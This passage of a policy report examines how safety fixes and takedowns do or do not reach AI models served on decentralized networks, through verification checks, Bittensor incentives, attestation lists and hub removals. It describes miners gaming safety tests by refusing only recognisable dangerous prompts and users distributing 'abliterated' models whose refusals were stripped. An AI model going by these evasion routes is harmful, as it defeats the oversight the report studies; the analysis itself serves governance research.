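where z is the model's score for a token plus that token's random number, v is the token the checker would have picked, and c is the one the node claims to have picked. The larger δ is, on average, the less likely it is that the node followed the specification. Activation-DiFR compares compressed internal states instead.

| Check | What the node has to send | Result in tests | Cost |
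|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | No errors in telling apart models, prompts or 16-bit and 32-bit precision | 81 milliseconds to check, in one comparison |
| Token-DiFR | Only the answer | Almost perfect detection of 4-bit weights within 300 tokens | No extra work for the node; the checker reruns the text |
| Activation-DiFR | A compressed internal state | Almost perfect detection of 4-bit weights within 2 tokens | 25–75% less data than earlier methods of this kind |

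Karvonen and colleagues mostly measured detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. Their methods were worse at detecting very small changes when the node and the checker used different hardware.

All these checks test whether a node ran the agreed model, and a node with a fix has not run it. One of the altered prompts in the TOPLOC tests told the model to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty, which is the same kind of change as a safety instruction to decline a dangerous subject. In the tests, at least 74 of the 128 exponents differed, so an owner who added such an instruction on their own could expect to fail the check.

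A small correction to the weights might pass TOPLOC's check. Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning is significantly harder to detect than a change of model. But if TOPLOC can't distinguish the corrected weights from the old ones, it also can't confirm that other nodes have installed the fix. Token-DiFR would probably give mixed results. A good refusal update changes few tokens on ordinary requests, so a corrected node would look honest there, but the difference would appear when it refused a dangerous request.

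A node with the right correction can still fail if it runs the wrong quantized copy of the model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that two 4-bit formats of the same model were easy to tell apart across two types of graphics card, but a change in the number of requests processed together was not detectable.

In the example with four nodes, TOPLOC would show that something in the chain had changed, but not where. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for split models that takes about 1% as much computation as the inference. Each node signs a record of the internal state it passes on, so the network can trace a difference to B. The checker then has to judge C and D on the input they received from B, because otherwise they would fail too, even though they ran exactly what they were supposed to.

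Cryptographic proofs would catch B as well. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides the calculation of a 70-billion-parameter model into pieces and proves only a random sample of them. If b of M pieces are wrong and the checker samples s, the chance of missing all the wrong ones is

q = C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The plan for that model has 161 pieces to sample from. If B's quarter accounts for 40 of them, a sample of ten finds at least one about 95% of the time. Proofs are expensive, however. Ong and colleagues estimated that zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the whole calculation, would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

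### What a failed check costs

In the Open Inference Market, the network holds back each payment for a period such as seven days. A worker that fails an audit loses everything it is still owed, and the network quarantines its identity. Lin and Zhang calculate that, under their example settings, about 0.32 audits per worker per day are enough to make cheating unprofitable. If only one owner installed a fix, their worker would face an audit about every three days at that rate, and they could lose a week's earnings.

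They also work out how accurate an audit has to be before honest people will take part. The condition is

f/d ≤ ε/γ

where f is the chance that an audit flags honest work, d is the chance that it catches a cheat, ε is the share of income that an honest owner will accept losing, and γ is the gain from cheating as a share of the payment. If owners accept a loss of 1%, cheating saves the whole payment and audits catch 90% of cheats, then f can be at most 0.9%. For an owner with a clearly detectable fix, though, an audit is as likely to flag the fix as it is to flag a cheat. Then f/d is about 1, which is 100 times the limit.

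The ODSI draft would not necessarily excuse B either, because it defines a result as correct only relative to a particular manifest and set of rules. It recommends keeping penalties in proportion to the evidence. It also suggests that unclear disagreements lead to more checks instead of punishment, but this doesn't apply to a clear difference between B's weights and the agreed ones.

A network can avoid this problem by approving both versions for a few weeks. Each node would declare which version it runs, and the checker would compare the node's output with that version, so owners could update early and still pass. After the deadline, only the corrected version would pass, which would give the remaining owners a reason to update. INTELLECT-2 suggests that this can work. The machines that generated text for its reinforcement learning needed new weights as training changed the model, and nodes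 earned rewards only for batches that passed the checks. But someone must first have the authority to announce a new version.

### What one owner can do alone

An owner who can't persuade the others can leave the network. In Petals, this has little effect if other nodes hold the same layers, because clients switch to those nodes. Even if no other node holds them, the remaining nodes change which layers they hold to replace the missing ones, provided they have enough memory.

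The owner of the first node in a chain can also try to filter requests. Nodes receive vectors instead of text, but Borzunov and colleagues warn that whoever holds the first layers can recover the words from these vectors. The first node also receives each new token of the answer, because the client sends it back through the chain. Its owner could therefore watch for dangerous requests and stop responding to them. The client would treat this as an ordinary failure, ban the node and send the saved request to another one, so the filter works only if every node with the first layers uses it. Filtering is harder at later nodes because their vectors are harder to interpret.

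On a network like BeeNet, where each machine runs a whole model, the machine's owner can see the full prompt. Declining a job there is safer for the owner than returning a corrected answer. An audit could flag the corrected answer as cheating, whereas the ODSI draft, for example, treats a failure to deliver as a reason to withhold pay or future work, not as proof of misconduct.

Users have a better option than node owners. Petals clients can add their own trained vectors to a request, and the nodes process them like any other input. Arif and colleagues' patch consists of 50 such vectors, so a user could in principle apply it without the nodes installing anything. The patch could also pass a check that counts the vectors as part of the request. The Petals developers ran a chat website that sent all its visitors' messages through one client. Whoever runs such a site can add a patch or a filter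 for all its visitors, though those who dislike the change can run their own client.

Petals also allows owners who agree on a fix to start a separate network. In the example, this would take only four willing owners, one for each quarter of the model. The old network would keep running alongside the new one.

### Attestation and the approved list

Attestation gives a network more control over what its nodes run. A machine's hardware signs a digest of its software, and a client sends the machine a request only if that digest is on a list of approved ones. For this to cover the model, the list must also include digests of the weights, or the approved software must load only approved weights.

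To distribute a fix, whoever controls the list adds the corrected version, gives owners time to install it and then removes the old one. After that, an owner has to update or stop receiving work. This is as close as a network of strangers comes to the power Anthropic had over Fable 5. The method also works for filters, which an audit of a few random requests might never trigger.

But on some networks, node owners can't filter the text a model processes because they can't see it. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes networks such as Phala, whose sealed hardware prevents even a machine's administrator from observing the calculation. Telegram's Cocoon, which also runs models on other people's machines, uses the same kind of hardware.

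Who may edit the list depends on where it is kept, not on the hardware. If the list is part of the client program, the program's publisher can change it. If it is on a blockchain, the rules there may give that power to one key holder, a committee or a vote of token holders. Customers can also keep their own lists. Wang and colleagues' VeriLLM paper describes Phala as letting people run standard packaged applications in sealed hardware, which suggests that whoever supplies the application chooses the model. If so, a fix has to reach each supplier separately, much as it has to reach the makers of derivatives on Hugging Face.

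Attestation also depends on the chip's manufacturer. The ODSI draft lists compromised hardware, outdated statements and side channels (leaks through things like timing) among the ways attestation can fail. Lin and Zhang plan to offer confidential computing only once the technology matures. The list controls only what the network serves, so an owner whose machine no longer qualifies can still run a public model privately.

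### The No-Off Problem

Long (2024) argues that nobody can unilaterally halt a model that many people train together, and calls this the "No-Off Problem". Hu and Rong extend the concern from training models to running them. They distinguish cases in which nobody can identify a responsible person from cases in which that person is known but can't change the system. Petals fits the second description fairly well because its developers are known, but its design gives them no way to change the weights on other people's machines.

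A safety flaw is arguably easier to fix in a model split across a network than in one whose weights are public. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, one saved copy is enough to keep the flawed version in use. If the weights exist only in pieces on different machines, no owner can run the model without the others, so those who hold one quarter could shut it down by withdrawing. If the flaw can be corrected in that quarter, they could also fix the model for everyone, and nobody could go back to the old version unless someone had saved the old layers.

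This power shrinks quickly as the network makes more copies. Suppose each quarter has n holders, and each holder independently agrees to withdraw with probability q. The model stops if all the holders of at least one quarter withdraw, which has the probability

1 − (1 − qⁿ)⁴

If q is 0.5, one holder per quarter of the model gives a 94% chance of stopping it. With three holders per quarter the chance is 41%, and with ten it is 0.4%. But a network with one holder per quarter would also fail whenever any holder's computer crashed. Wang and colleagues therefore tell networks, in their ODSI draft, to make sure no single holder becomes a point of failure. This is sensible for reliability, but it also makes the model much harder to stop.

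The pieces of the model also have to stay separate. In Petals, nodes move to different layers as demand changes, so in a similar network a node owner who saved each layer it hosted could eventually assemble the whole model. Several owners could do it faster by pooling their layers. ODSI allows, but does not require, networks in which nobody holds the full weights. This was not a concern for Petals, since the models it served were already public.

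So the argument applies to a network that would have to be built for the purpose, with weights that were never published and few copies of each piece. Sealed hardware could help by preventing owners from copying their layers. It would also make the approved list more important, because if the rules let nobody change it, a flaw in the model stays as long as the network runs.

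## Who controls changes in crypto-incentivized model markets

Bittensor is a blockchain that pays people in its own token, TAO, for AI work such as answering requests to a model. As in Petals, independent owners run the machines. But on Bittensor their income depends on how other participants score their work, so whoever sets the scoring rules can financially reward or penalize owners for adopting a safety fix.

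### How scores become payments

Bittensor consists of separate markets called subnets, and Bittensor's *The network* describes the roles in each. The owner registers the subnet and decides what work it pays for. Miners do the work, and subnet validators test and score them. To qualify, a validator needs enough stake, meaning tokens that it owns or that other people have placed behind it. The blockchain records the scores and pays out new tokens, while the models run on the miners' own machines. By default, the owner gets 18% of the new tokens, the miners 41%, and the validators and their backers 41%.

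Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* gives the formula that combines the scores. Let Sᵢ be validator i's share of the stake and Wᵢ the score it gives a certain miner. The chain first finds a benchmark, B, which is the highest score that validators with at least half the stake gave or exceeded. It then cuts every higher score down to B and adds up the results:

R = Σ Sᵢ × min(Wᵢ, B)

Bittensor pays each miner in proportion to its R.

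Suppose that ten miners serve the same model, and each validator divides a total score of 1 equally among them. One miner installs a safety fix, and validators with 30% of the stake reward it by raising its score to 0.4 and splitting the remaining 0.6 among the other nine. If the chain counted these scores in full, the miner's share of the pay would rise from 10% to 19%. But validators with most of the stake still give the miner only 0.1, so the chain cuts the 0.4 to 0.1 and the miner gets about 11%. If validators with 60% of the stake raised its score to 0.4, the miner would get about 32%.

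The 30% would also lose money because, according to Bittensor's *Bonds penalty*, a validator by default earns nothing on the part of a score that the chain cuts. Lui and Sun (2025) describe the design as resisting collusion by validators with up to half the stake, but it equally resists a minority that means well.

Fixing a safety flaw could require changing the blockchain, a subnet's scoring program, or the model a miner serves, and different people control each.

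| What changes | Who can change it | When it takes effect | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blockchain's code | Two of three keyholders | When they sign a tested upgrade | Any two keyholders, by not signing |
| A subnet's scoring program | The owner writes it and subnet validators run it | At the next payment round, 72 minutes away at most by default | Validators with more than half the stake, by not running it |
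| The model a miner serves | The miner, unless the subnet's software fixes the version | Immediately | Nobody directly, but validators can cut the miner's pay |

### Who holds the keys to the blockchain

On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI, a major subnet developer, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre", as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported, and TAO fell 15% before partly recovering. Dare accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant's subnets, restricting the team's moderation rights and using token sales to pressure it. Unchained's *Covenant AI Calls Bittensor Decentralization Theatre, Exits Network as TAO Falls 15%* also reports the broader charge that Steeves effectively controlled the Triumvirate, the three-member body at the top of the network,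 and deployed changes on his own. The next day, Steeves denied being able to suspend a subnet's payments at all, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

Published accounts of who governs Bittensor contradict each other. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) describes a move to decisions made on the blockchain that no central body can override. Bittensor's older documentation describes an elected Senate that had to approve the Triumvirate's proposals. A draft page from Bittensor describes a new voting system in the present tense, but Taostats (2026), a site that tracks the network, noted on June 11 that the code was unfinished and had not reached even the first test network.

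Bittensor's official *Governance* documentation says that there is no on-chain voting and that developers have removed the Senate's code. Privileged changes go through an account called sudo, which the Triumvirate controls with three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, the organization behind Bittensor. Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated on August 3, says that the new voting system is not in use on the main network. Bittensor's *Releases* lists upgrades through October and does not mention the system's launch. In the release instructions online in December, the final step is still for two of the three keyholders to sign.

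Dare was therefore right that control is centralized, but the documentation doesn't support the stronger claim that one person has it, since a single key isn't enough. Steeves's denial is consistent with this, but two keyholders together could install code that stopped a subnet's payments. The code doesn't show whether Steeves could get a second keyholder to sign. A large holder of a subnet's token can also reduce the subnet's payments without any key by selling the token, because the payments depend on its market price.

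The machines that produce blocks are under similar control. Bittensor's *Chain consensus* describes a fixed set of approved block producers, which the network's administrators can change. These are a different kind of validator from those that score miners. Within roughly a year, Bittensor plans to let stake determine who produces blocks.

### How a blockchain upgrade reaches every node

Bittensor's *Release process* describes how an upgrade gets to the main network:

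1. A program builds the new code once, in a way that lets anyone repeat the build and get exactly the same file.
2. The file runs on a development network and then on a test network, with automatic checks on both.
3. A reviewer approves it, and an automated account submits it to the main network.
4. Two of the three Triumvirate members sign.

Signers and outsiders can confirm that the upgrade file matches the public code by rebuilding it themselves, a check that is hard to do for a retrained model. Rao Foundation's *Runtime 448 (proposed)*, a notice for one upgrade, gives each Triumvirate member a command for signing and recommends that they rebuild the code independently before using it.

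Nodes load the new code from the blockchain. In *The V431 Upgrade*, Arbos (2026) tells node operators that they don't need to install anything to keep up with the chain. Uptake of such an upgrade therefore goes from zero to nearly 100% at once, as with Anthropic's classifier for Fable 5.

Upgrades are also frequent. The release list includes six in July 2026 and five in August. One of the August upgrades changed the rules for taking over a subnet, and the next one listed raised the cost of a takeover again. An urgent fix still has to pass through both test networks, though the documentation also mentions that someone could deploy code outside this pipeline.

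An upgrade to the chain could change how it pays miners, or stop it from paying a subnet, but it would not change a language model, because the weights stay on the miners' disks.

### Changing what a subnet rewards

The owner of a subnet publishes a program that tests and scores miners, and the subnet's validators run it. Bittensor's *Understanding Incentive Mechanisms* advises owners to expect frequent updates, partly because miners keep finding ways to score well without doing the intended work. An owner who wanted miners to install a safety fix could add a test for it, but the test would have little effect until validators with half the stake ran the new version. Half is Bittensor's default threshold, and only the Triumvirate can change it.

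One party may hold a subnet's owner key while another runs the subnet. Astrid Intelligence's *Subnet 127 update* announced that another team, Zils, would operate the subnet while Astrid, a listed company, kept the key. Someone reporting a flaw there might need to contact both.

If an owner ignores a flaw, someone else can try to take over the subnet. Since July 2026, people who lock up a subnet's tokens build up a score called conviction. Arbos gives a time constant of about 43 days for tokens locked indefinitely, so someone who locks a share m of the subnet's tokens has, after t days, a conviction of

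c = m(1 − e^(−t/43))

A later upgrade set the takeover threshold at 18%, held by one account. An outsider would reach it in about 55 days by locking 25% of the eligible tokens, or in about 99 days by locking 20%. Subnets less than a year old are exempt. A takeover could rescue a neglected subnet, but it is much too slow and expensive for an urgent fix.

Validators can act faster by cutting off all the miners' pay. If they give their entire score to the subnet owner's key, the chain destroys the tokens miners would have earned. Once validators with enough stake do this, the rest have to follow or lose income. Bittensor's *Subnet Code of Conduct (Draft)*, an unofficial document from March 2026, describes this as an established way to punish harmful subnets. It tells owners not to tolerate malware, botnets or child sexual abuse material. It also recommends a warning first, and lets an owner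 publish a patch and ask for a new review.

This takedown works through financial pressure. It penalizes miners who have installed a fix as much as those who haven't, and a miner with customers outside Bittensor can keep serving the model.

### A miner who refuses alone

Suppose ten miners share $1,000 a day in proportion to their scores. Each validator sends 100 test requests, ten of them dangerous, and gives a point for every answer that matches the unpatched model's. All ten miners score 100 and earn $100 a day.

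One miner installs a refusal update. Its model now declines all ten dangerous requests and three harmless ones, so its score falls to 87. It earns $88.15, and the other nine miners earn $101.32 each. Making its model safer has cut the miner's income by 12% and raised its competitors' income. The miner also ranks last, and when a Bittensor subnet is full, a newcomer replaces the lowest-ranked miner whose initial protection period has ended. Under a stricter check, like those for detecting a substituted model, the miner might earn nothing.

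Now the owner changes one rule so that refusing each of the ten dangerous requests earns the point, and validators adopt the change. The patched miner scores 97 and the others score 90.

| | Patched miner | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone patches | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| One patched, old rule | $88.15 | $101.32 |
| One patched, new rule | $106.95 | $99.23 |

The others now have a reason to install the update too. Once they all do, everyone is back to $100, but a miner who removed the update would drop to $93.46.

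Whether the new rule works depends on how much the fix over-refuses. If a share d of the tests is dangerous and the patched model wrongly declines a share h of all tests, patching raises a miner's score only if

d > h

If only two in every 100 requests were dangerous, instead of ten, the same update would lose money even under the new rule. The owner could add more tests with dangerous requests or award w points for each correct refusal, which would change the condition to wd > h. The second option is cheaper, but it also reduces the financial loss from refusing too often.

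Bittensor also lets an owner run several scoring systems in one subnet and assign each a share of the payments. The owner in the example could keep paying $900 through the old test and divide the other $100 equally among miners that pass a safety test. The first miner to patch would get the whole $100, but each miner's share would shrink as more patched. The last two of the ten would earn more by not patching, so only eight would patch. That might be enough for a flaw that harms customers at random, but someone looking for dangerous answers could try miners until one complied.

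Miners may also satisfy the test without fixing the flaw. A miner who can recognize the ten dangerous requests can refuse only those and answer everything else as before. Bittensor's guidance for owners suggests varying the test inputs and mixing in real customers' requests, which would make the dangerous ones harder to recognize. But the draft code of conduct asks owners to publish everything validators need for scoring, and an owner who kept the dangerous prompts secret would have to explain why.

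### Chutes

Chutes is a Bittensor subnet that sells inference, and the company that runs the service, also called Chutes, is registered in Delaware. In its terms of November 1, 2026, the company reserves the right to change, limit or retire any model at any time, and to make any model unavailable in any location. TAO Daily's *Bittensor’s Biggest Subnet Speaks Out* contrasts Chutes with centralized platforms, which can restrict access because of their policies or a customer's location, but the terms allow Chutes to do the same.

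The terms prohibit jailbreaking and many other uses, including malware and exploit code, biological and chemical weapons, fraud, election disinformation, and sexual images of real people without their consent. Customers need written permission to test the platform for vulnerabilities unless they use its disclosure process.

Chutes has two main groups of models, confidential and standard. Confidential models run in sealed hardware that independent miners supply. If a customer also turns on end-to-end encryption, Chutes's servers cannot read the requests they pass on, so a filter would have to run inside the sealed hardware. Standard models may instead be run by an outside inference company on its own infrastructure, with its own filters that Chutes does not control. That company is then largely responsible for fixing a flaw in the model, much as with any hosted model.

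Customers can also deploy their own models. Chutes does not review these in advance, but it can remove any that it reasonably believes break its terms or pose a risk to others. The company accepts abuse reports by email and does not promise to monitor how people use the models.

Chutes' instructions for miners describe another form of central control. Miners decide which applications to run, and Chutes encourages them to rewrite the program that makes this choice. But the standard setup lists only one subnet validator, which also supplies the software packages the miners run. The company says running a validator is extremely complex and expensive, and hopes most other validators will delegate the job. This arrangement fits poorly with the draft code of conduct, which discourages dependence on an owner's servers. But it could make a safety fix easier to distribute, because Chutes could put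 a corrected package where miners already get their software.

Under these instructions, a miner's pay depends on its total computing time over the past seven days, including bonuses for being the first to run an application. Refusing a request, as in the example above, would therefore not change a miner's points. The incentive to install a fix would have to come from elsewhere, for instance if Chutes stopped sending work to the old version.

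### Stopping the chain

A few people can stop Bittensor quickly in an emergency. On July 2, 2024, a thief began emptying users' wallets at 7:06 p.m. UTC. The Opentensor Foundation noticed unusual transfers at 7:26 and had the chain in "safe mode" by 7:41, according to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem*. The foundation put the block producers behind a firewall so that no other node could connect, and all transactions stopped.

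A fake version of Bittensor's own software caused the thefts. The attacker altered a single file, which handles wallets, and used leaked credentials to publish the package on PyPI, where Python programmers download packages. *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), by Manifold, a team that builds on the network, dates the upload to May 22. The foundation stopped the chain 15 minutes after it noticed the thefts, but by then the package had been available for almost six weeks. Stopping the chain also didn't remove the package from anyone's computer.

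The chain froze in May 2025, and its operators restarted it. With a small, approved set of block producers, a restart requires only a few known people to cooperate.

Halting the blockchain would be a weak response to a flaw in a model, because inference takes place outside the blockchain and miners can still answer requests while it is down. Miners would stop being paid, and some would eventually turn their machines to other work, but the halt would also cut off every subnet unrelated to the flaw.

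### Keys, delays and contracts that nobody can change

Other token markets keep their rules in smart contracts, which are programs stored on a shared blockchain such as Ethereum. Normally nobody can edit a contract after it is published, so developers who want to make repairs later often publish two. Users send requests to the first contract, which passes them to the second, and whoever holds a special key can replace the second. How quickly a flaw can be fixed depends on how control of that key is arranged.

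| Arrangement | How fast a fix can apply | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One key | Within minutes | Anyone who steals the key controls the market |
| Several keys (a "multisignature") | When enough keyholders sign | Too few may be available, or they may disagree |
| Keys and a compulsory delay | When the delay ends | Attackers can study the fix while they wait |
| A pause function | Within minutes | It stops harmless use too, and repairs nothing |
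| No key | Never | Developers can only publish a new contract and ask people to move |

A delay before changes take effect protects users from the keyholders by giving users time to withdraw their money if they dislike a change. For an urgent safety fix, the delay is mostly harmful. Some designs try to protect users and still allow a fast response by combining a long delay for upgrades with an immediate power to pause.

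Bittensor's planned voting system would add a delay that voters can shorten. The Triumvirate would have seven days to approve a proposal. Up to 32 of the largest subnet owners and validators would then have at least a day to object, unless 75% voted in favor, in which case the change would take effect in the next block. If 51% voted against it, it would fail. With all 32 seats filled by different people, it would take 24 votes to speed up a fix and 17 to stop it. An upgrade that everyone wanted could pass within minutes, while a disputed one could take nine days. If neither threshold were met, the proposal the Triumvirate had approved would pass automatically.

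Contracts that nobody can change, such as the core ones of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, rule out this kind of repair. A model market with a permanent payment contract may still be able to replace a flawed model, though. If the contract pays whoever the validators score highly, the validators can reward a corrected model. But if the contract contains the digest of the only approved set of weights, the market will keep paying for the flawed version as long as it operates.

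### Getting many owners to act together

A flaw in Solana, a large public blockchain, could have let an attacker crash validators and stop the network. In August 2024, developers and the Solana Foundation privately contacted the validators' operators and gave them a patch. They made the flaw public only after operators with more than two-thirds of the network's stake had installed it.

The Solana foundation's ability to message operators privately was an advantage for safety, though critics took the messages as evidence that the network is less decentralized than it appears. The foundation knew how to reach the operators, and the operators stood to lose money if the network stopped. Neither is true of most people who run an open-weight model. Patching Solana was also easier because the network can keep producing blocks when two-thirds of the stake has the patch. If a flaw lets a model help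 with a crime, the unpatched third would still be a problem.

The Internet Computer is a blockchain network that hosts websites and other programs on its nodes. Its token holders can vote publicly to remove a program, and the network then carries out the result without asking each node owner. A copyright complaint over a Nintendo game led to one such vote. Debating a copied game in public doesn't make the harm much worse, but attackers would learn where to look from a public debate about a jailbreak while voting was still open. A network that relied on votes would therefore need a way to pause a model before discussing it.

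Akash is a market for rented computing power. Customers describe the program they want to run, providers bid for the job, and the customer picks one. Each provider decides whether to host a program, but the customer is effectively the operator and the one to contact about a flaw. No validators score the model's answers, so the customer can add a refusal update or a filter without being penalized for departing from a reference model. If the customer refuses to fix the flaw, the provider can end the rental but can't stop the customer from taking the same program to another provider.

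## Takedowns by model hubs, gateways, payment firms and compute providers

A provider on Akash that ends a customer's rental carries out a small takedown, but it controls only its own machines. Similarly, model hubs, payment companies and other intermediaries can stop supplying something that people need to get the model, use it or earn money from it, but they can't install a fix on someone else's computer.

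### What a hub can do, and what deletion leaves behind

A hub can restrict a model without deleting it. In 2023, Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* listed four ways the company can respond when users flag a model as high-risk: make it less visible in the trending list and feeds, ask the owner to gate it, ask the owner to make it private, or disable access. To download a gated model's files, people must sign in and accept conditions or request access. Gating also gives the owner a list of people to warn if someone later finds a flaw, though the list doesn't include anyone who got the model from a third party.

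Hugging Face relies partly on users to find dangerous models. Its *Moderation* page explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. The owner can then respond, but a detailed complaint about a dangerous model also publicizes what the model can do.

Hugging Face has more power over Spaces, the small web applications that it hosts, because they don't run on users' computers. In *Illegal or restricted content*, an employee, no-mad, told the owner of a Space that the company had flagged it over material in its image gallery. The owner could still edit the page, and the company would restore it once the owner removed the material or added guardrails. In this case, Hugging Face used the takedown to get a fix installed, much as an operator would.

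When a hub disables a page that holds a model's weights, it only stops new downloads from that page. People who already have the files can keep running them. Quantized copies and fine-tunes on other pages stay up unless the hub removes them too, and other websites may host identical copies. People can also share the files by torrent, which sends pieces of a file directly between users' computers. No company stores a torrent's files centrally, so they stay available as long as enough people keep sharing them.

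Some people make these copies before any takedown. A December 2026 post on a Korean developers' forum describes a members-only torrent archive of 33 open models, 23 of them with their refusals removed. The archive rewards members most for storing a model that has only one copy. All the original pages were still on Hugging Face when the post appeared.

Deleting a model's page can also make a flaw harder to fix. In August 2024 Runway, a company that makes AI video tools, deleted its Hugging Face pages, including the one for the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. Many programs loaded that model by name, and they failed on new computers until someone pointed them to a copy elsewhere. A developer that wants to correct a model would do better to replace the files and leave the page up, where users can also look for a warning.

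### Hugging Face's record in 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That is only about 0.2% of the models on the site, but the number has grown quickly. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports over 6,000 "abliterated" models, with weights edited to stop them refusing requests, up from about 600 in 2024.

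Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, has a copy of the policy dated April 10, 2025, and last captured it on October 21, 2026. The policy allows Hugging Face to remove content and close accounts, and users can complain about a decision by email or take it to a certified dispute body. The company can act immediately on clear violations and restrict other material case by case. ConductAtlas points out that the case-by-case clause doesn't define the criteria or the process.

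In early October Hugging Face took down a modified model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same person's other modified models were still available in November. One was based on the same original model as the deleted one and, by its creator's account, refused 7.5% of harmful requests, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other people's models marketed for cyberattacks were still available too. One model's creators said they had tested it by producing working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not the others.

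One possible explanation is that the policy prohibits models designed for attacks, and a model with its refusals removed wasn't necessarily designed for attacks. That could explain the models advertised only as "unrestricted", but not the ones whose descriptions mention offensive hacking. The company therefore either applies its policy unevenly or has reasons it hasn't published.

GitHub, the largest website for sharing program code, has more specific rules. Its synthetic media policy bans tools meant to make sexual images of people without their consent, and GitHub looks at how a project is configured and marketed. It allows hacking material useful for security research and restricts it only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. Judging a project by its marketing takes little effort and is fairly predictable, but an uploader can get around it by rewriting the description.

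Testing what a model does is harder to evade. In late June, the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces for its report *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). It gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked in one plain sentence for a topless version. Seven of the nine produced one. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that mainstream products such as ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

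AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces to see what people asked for. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualize a person. The share of requests targeting minors was 6.7% in the report and up to 4.5% in a later technical note. After learning of the findings, France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

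Hugging Face hosted the applications and its policy already prohibited such images, so it could have suspended the applications or required a filter. It could also have searched for them automatically. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that tests whether a Space can produce these images, and ran it on Hugging Face. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, explain that detecting nudity isn't enough, because people also make explicit images with consent. The test must also establish that the person in the original picture is still recognizable in the result.

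A similar test for downloadable language models would cost more, because the hub would have to load and question each one. Testing all three million would be expensive, but it seems feasible to test the few thousand that uploaders have tagged as lacking safeguards, although uploaders could respond by dropping the tags.

Nvidia may soon control these decisions at Hugging Face, which it agreed in September to buy for $12.93 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the hub would keep supporting open models from every developer and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. The hub could keep both promises whether it was strict or lenient about stripped models. Nvidia has a larger reputation to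 protect than Hugging Face does, but it also sells chips to the people who run open models.

### WizardLM-2 and Civitai

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft released WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight models, and withdrew it within about a day. The team said it had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. People had already downloaded the weights under a licence that let them share the files, and copies soon appeared on Hugging Face. OpenRouter, which forwards customers' requests to companies that run models, kept offering the largest version long afterward. Microsoft had withdrawn the models because of a missing test, not a known flaw, so people who kept copies didn't learn whether the models were dangerous.

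Civitai's removals were far larger. Civitai hosts image-generating models, and many of its users had uploaded small add-on models that reproduce a particular real person's appearance. Payment processors objected to the sexual images that people made with these add-ons. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people and, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, deleted at least 50,000.

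Civitai gave the uploaders short notice. Users had already begun organizing an archive on the chat service Discord, and the announcement sped up their work. They wrote software to copy models to Hugging Face in batches and gave the copies uninformative names such as "Test model". A separate website let people look up a deleted model and find its new address. 404 Media used a list of deleted models from two researchers at the University of Zurich and found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the total.

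That is the minimum number that survived, because members of the Discord group were still uploading models when 404 Media published its article, and other copies were on private computers. But the new copies were much harder to find. A search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would not have found them, whereas on Civitai the name was usually the title.

The payment companies achieved this without examining individual models. A hub that sells subscriptions or credits needs card payments for its whole business, so it may give up one category of models to keep accepting cards. The same pressure has little effect on a volunteer who shares files for free or a market that pays in tokens. It also tends to be broad. Most of the re-uploaded models depicted female celebrities, for example, but two depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might reasonably want to mock.

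### Measuring the effect of a removal

In May 2026 a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool appeared on Hugging Face and installed software that steals passwords. It had about 244,000 downloads before its removal, according to CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026), though the attackers may have inflated that number to make the page look popular. The page briefly reached the top of the trending list. Moving a suspicious model down that list during an investigation, before any decision to delete it, would therefore help.

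In November, Hugging Face disabled five malicious models after 2,428 downloads. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes how a researcher found them by scanning all 3,273,389 public models on the site. Some were less than a week old, so the hub acted quickly. But one copy was still available from Ollama's library, which Hugging Face doesn't control.

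*Deepfakes on Demand* found nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable models of real people, most of them on Civitai. They had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads per model. A few popular models probably account for many of these downloads, but a typical model may well have been on dozens or hundreds of computers when Civitai deleted its collection.

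None of these sources measured use after the removal. Download counts can't measure it, because they stop when the page disappears and never include people who copy the file from each other. The best available evidence would be the records of a service such as OpenRouter, which could compare requests for a model before and after its developer withdrew it. Those records would still leave out everyone who runs the model at home.

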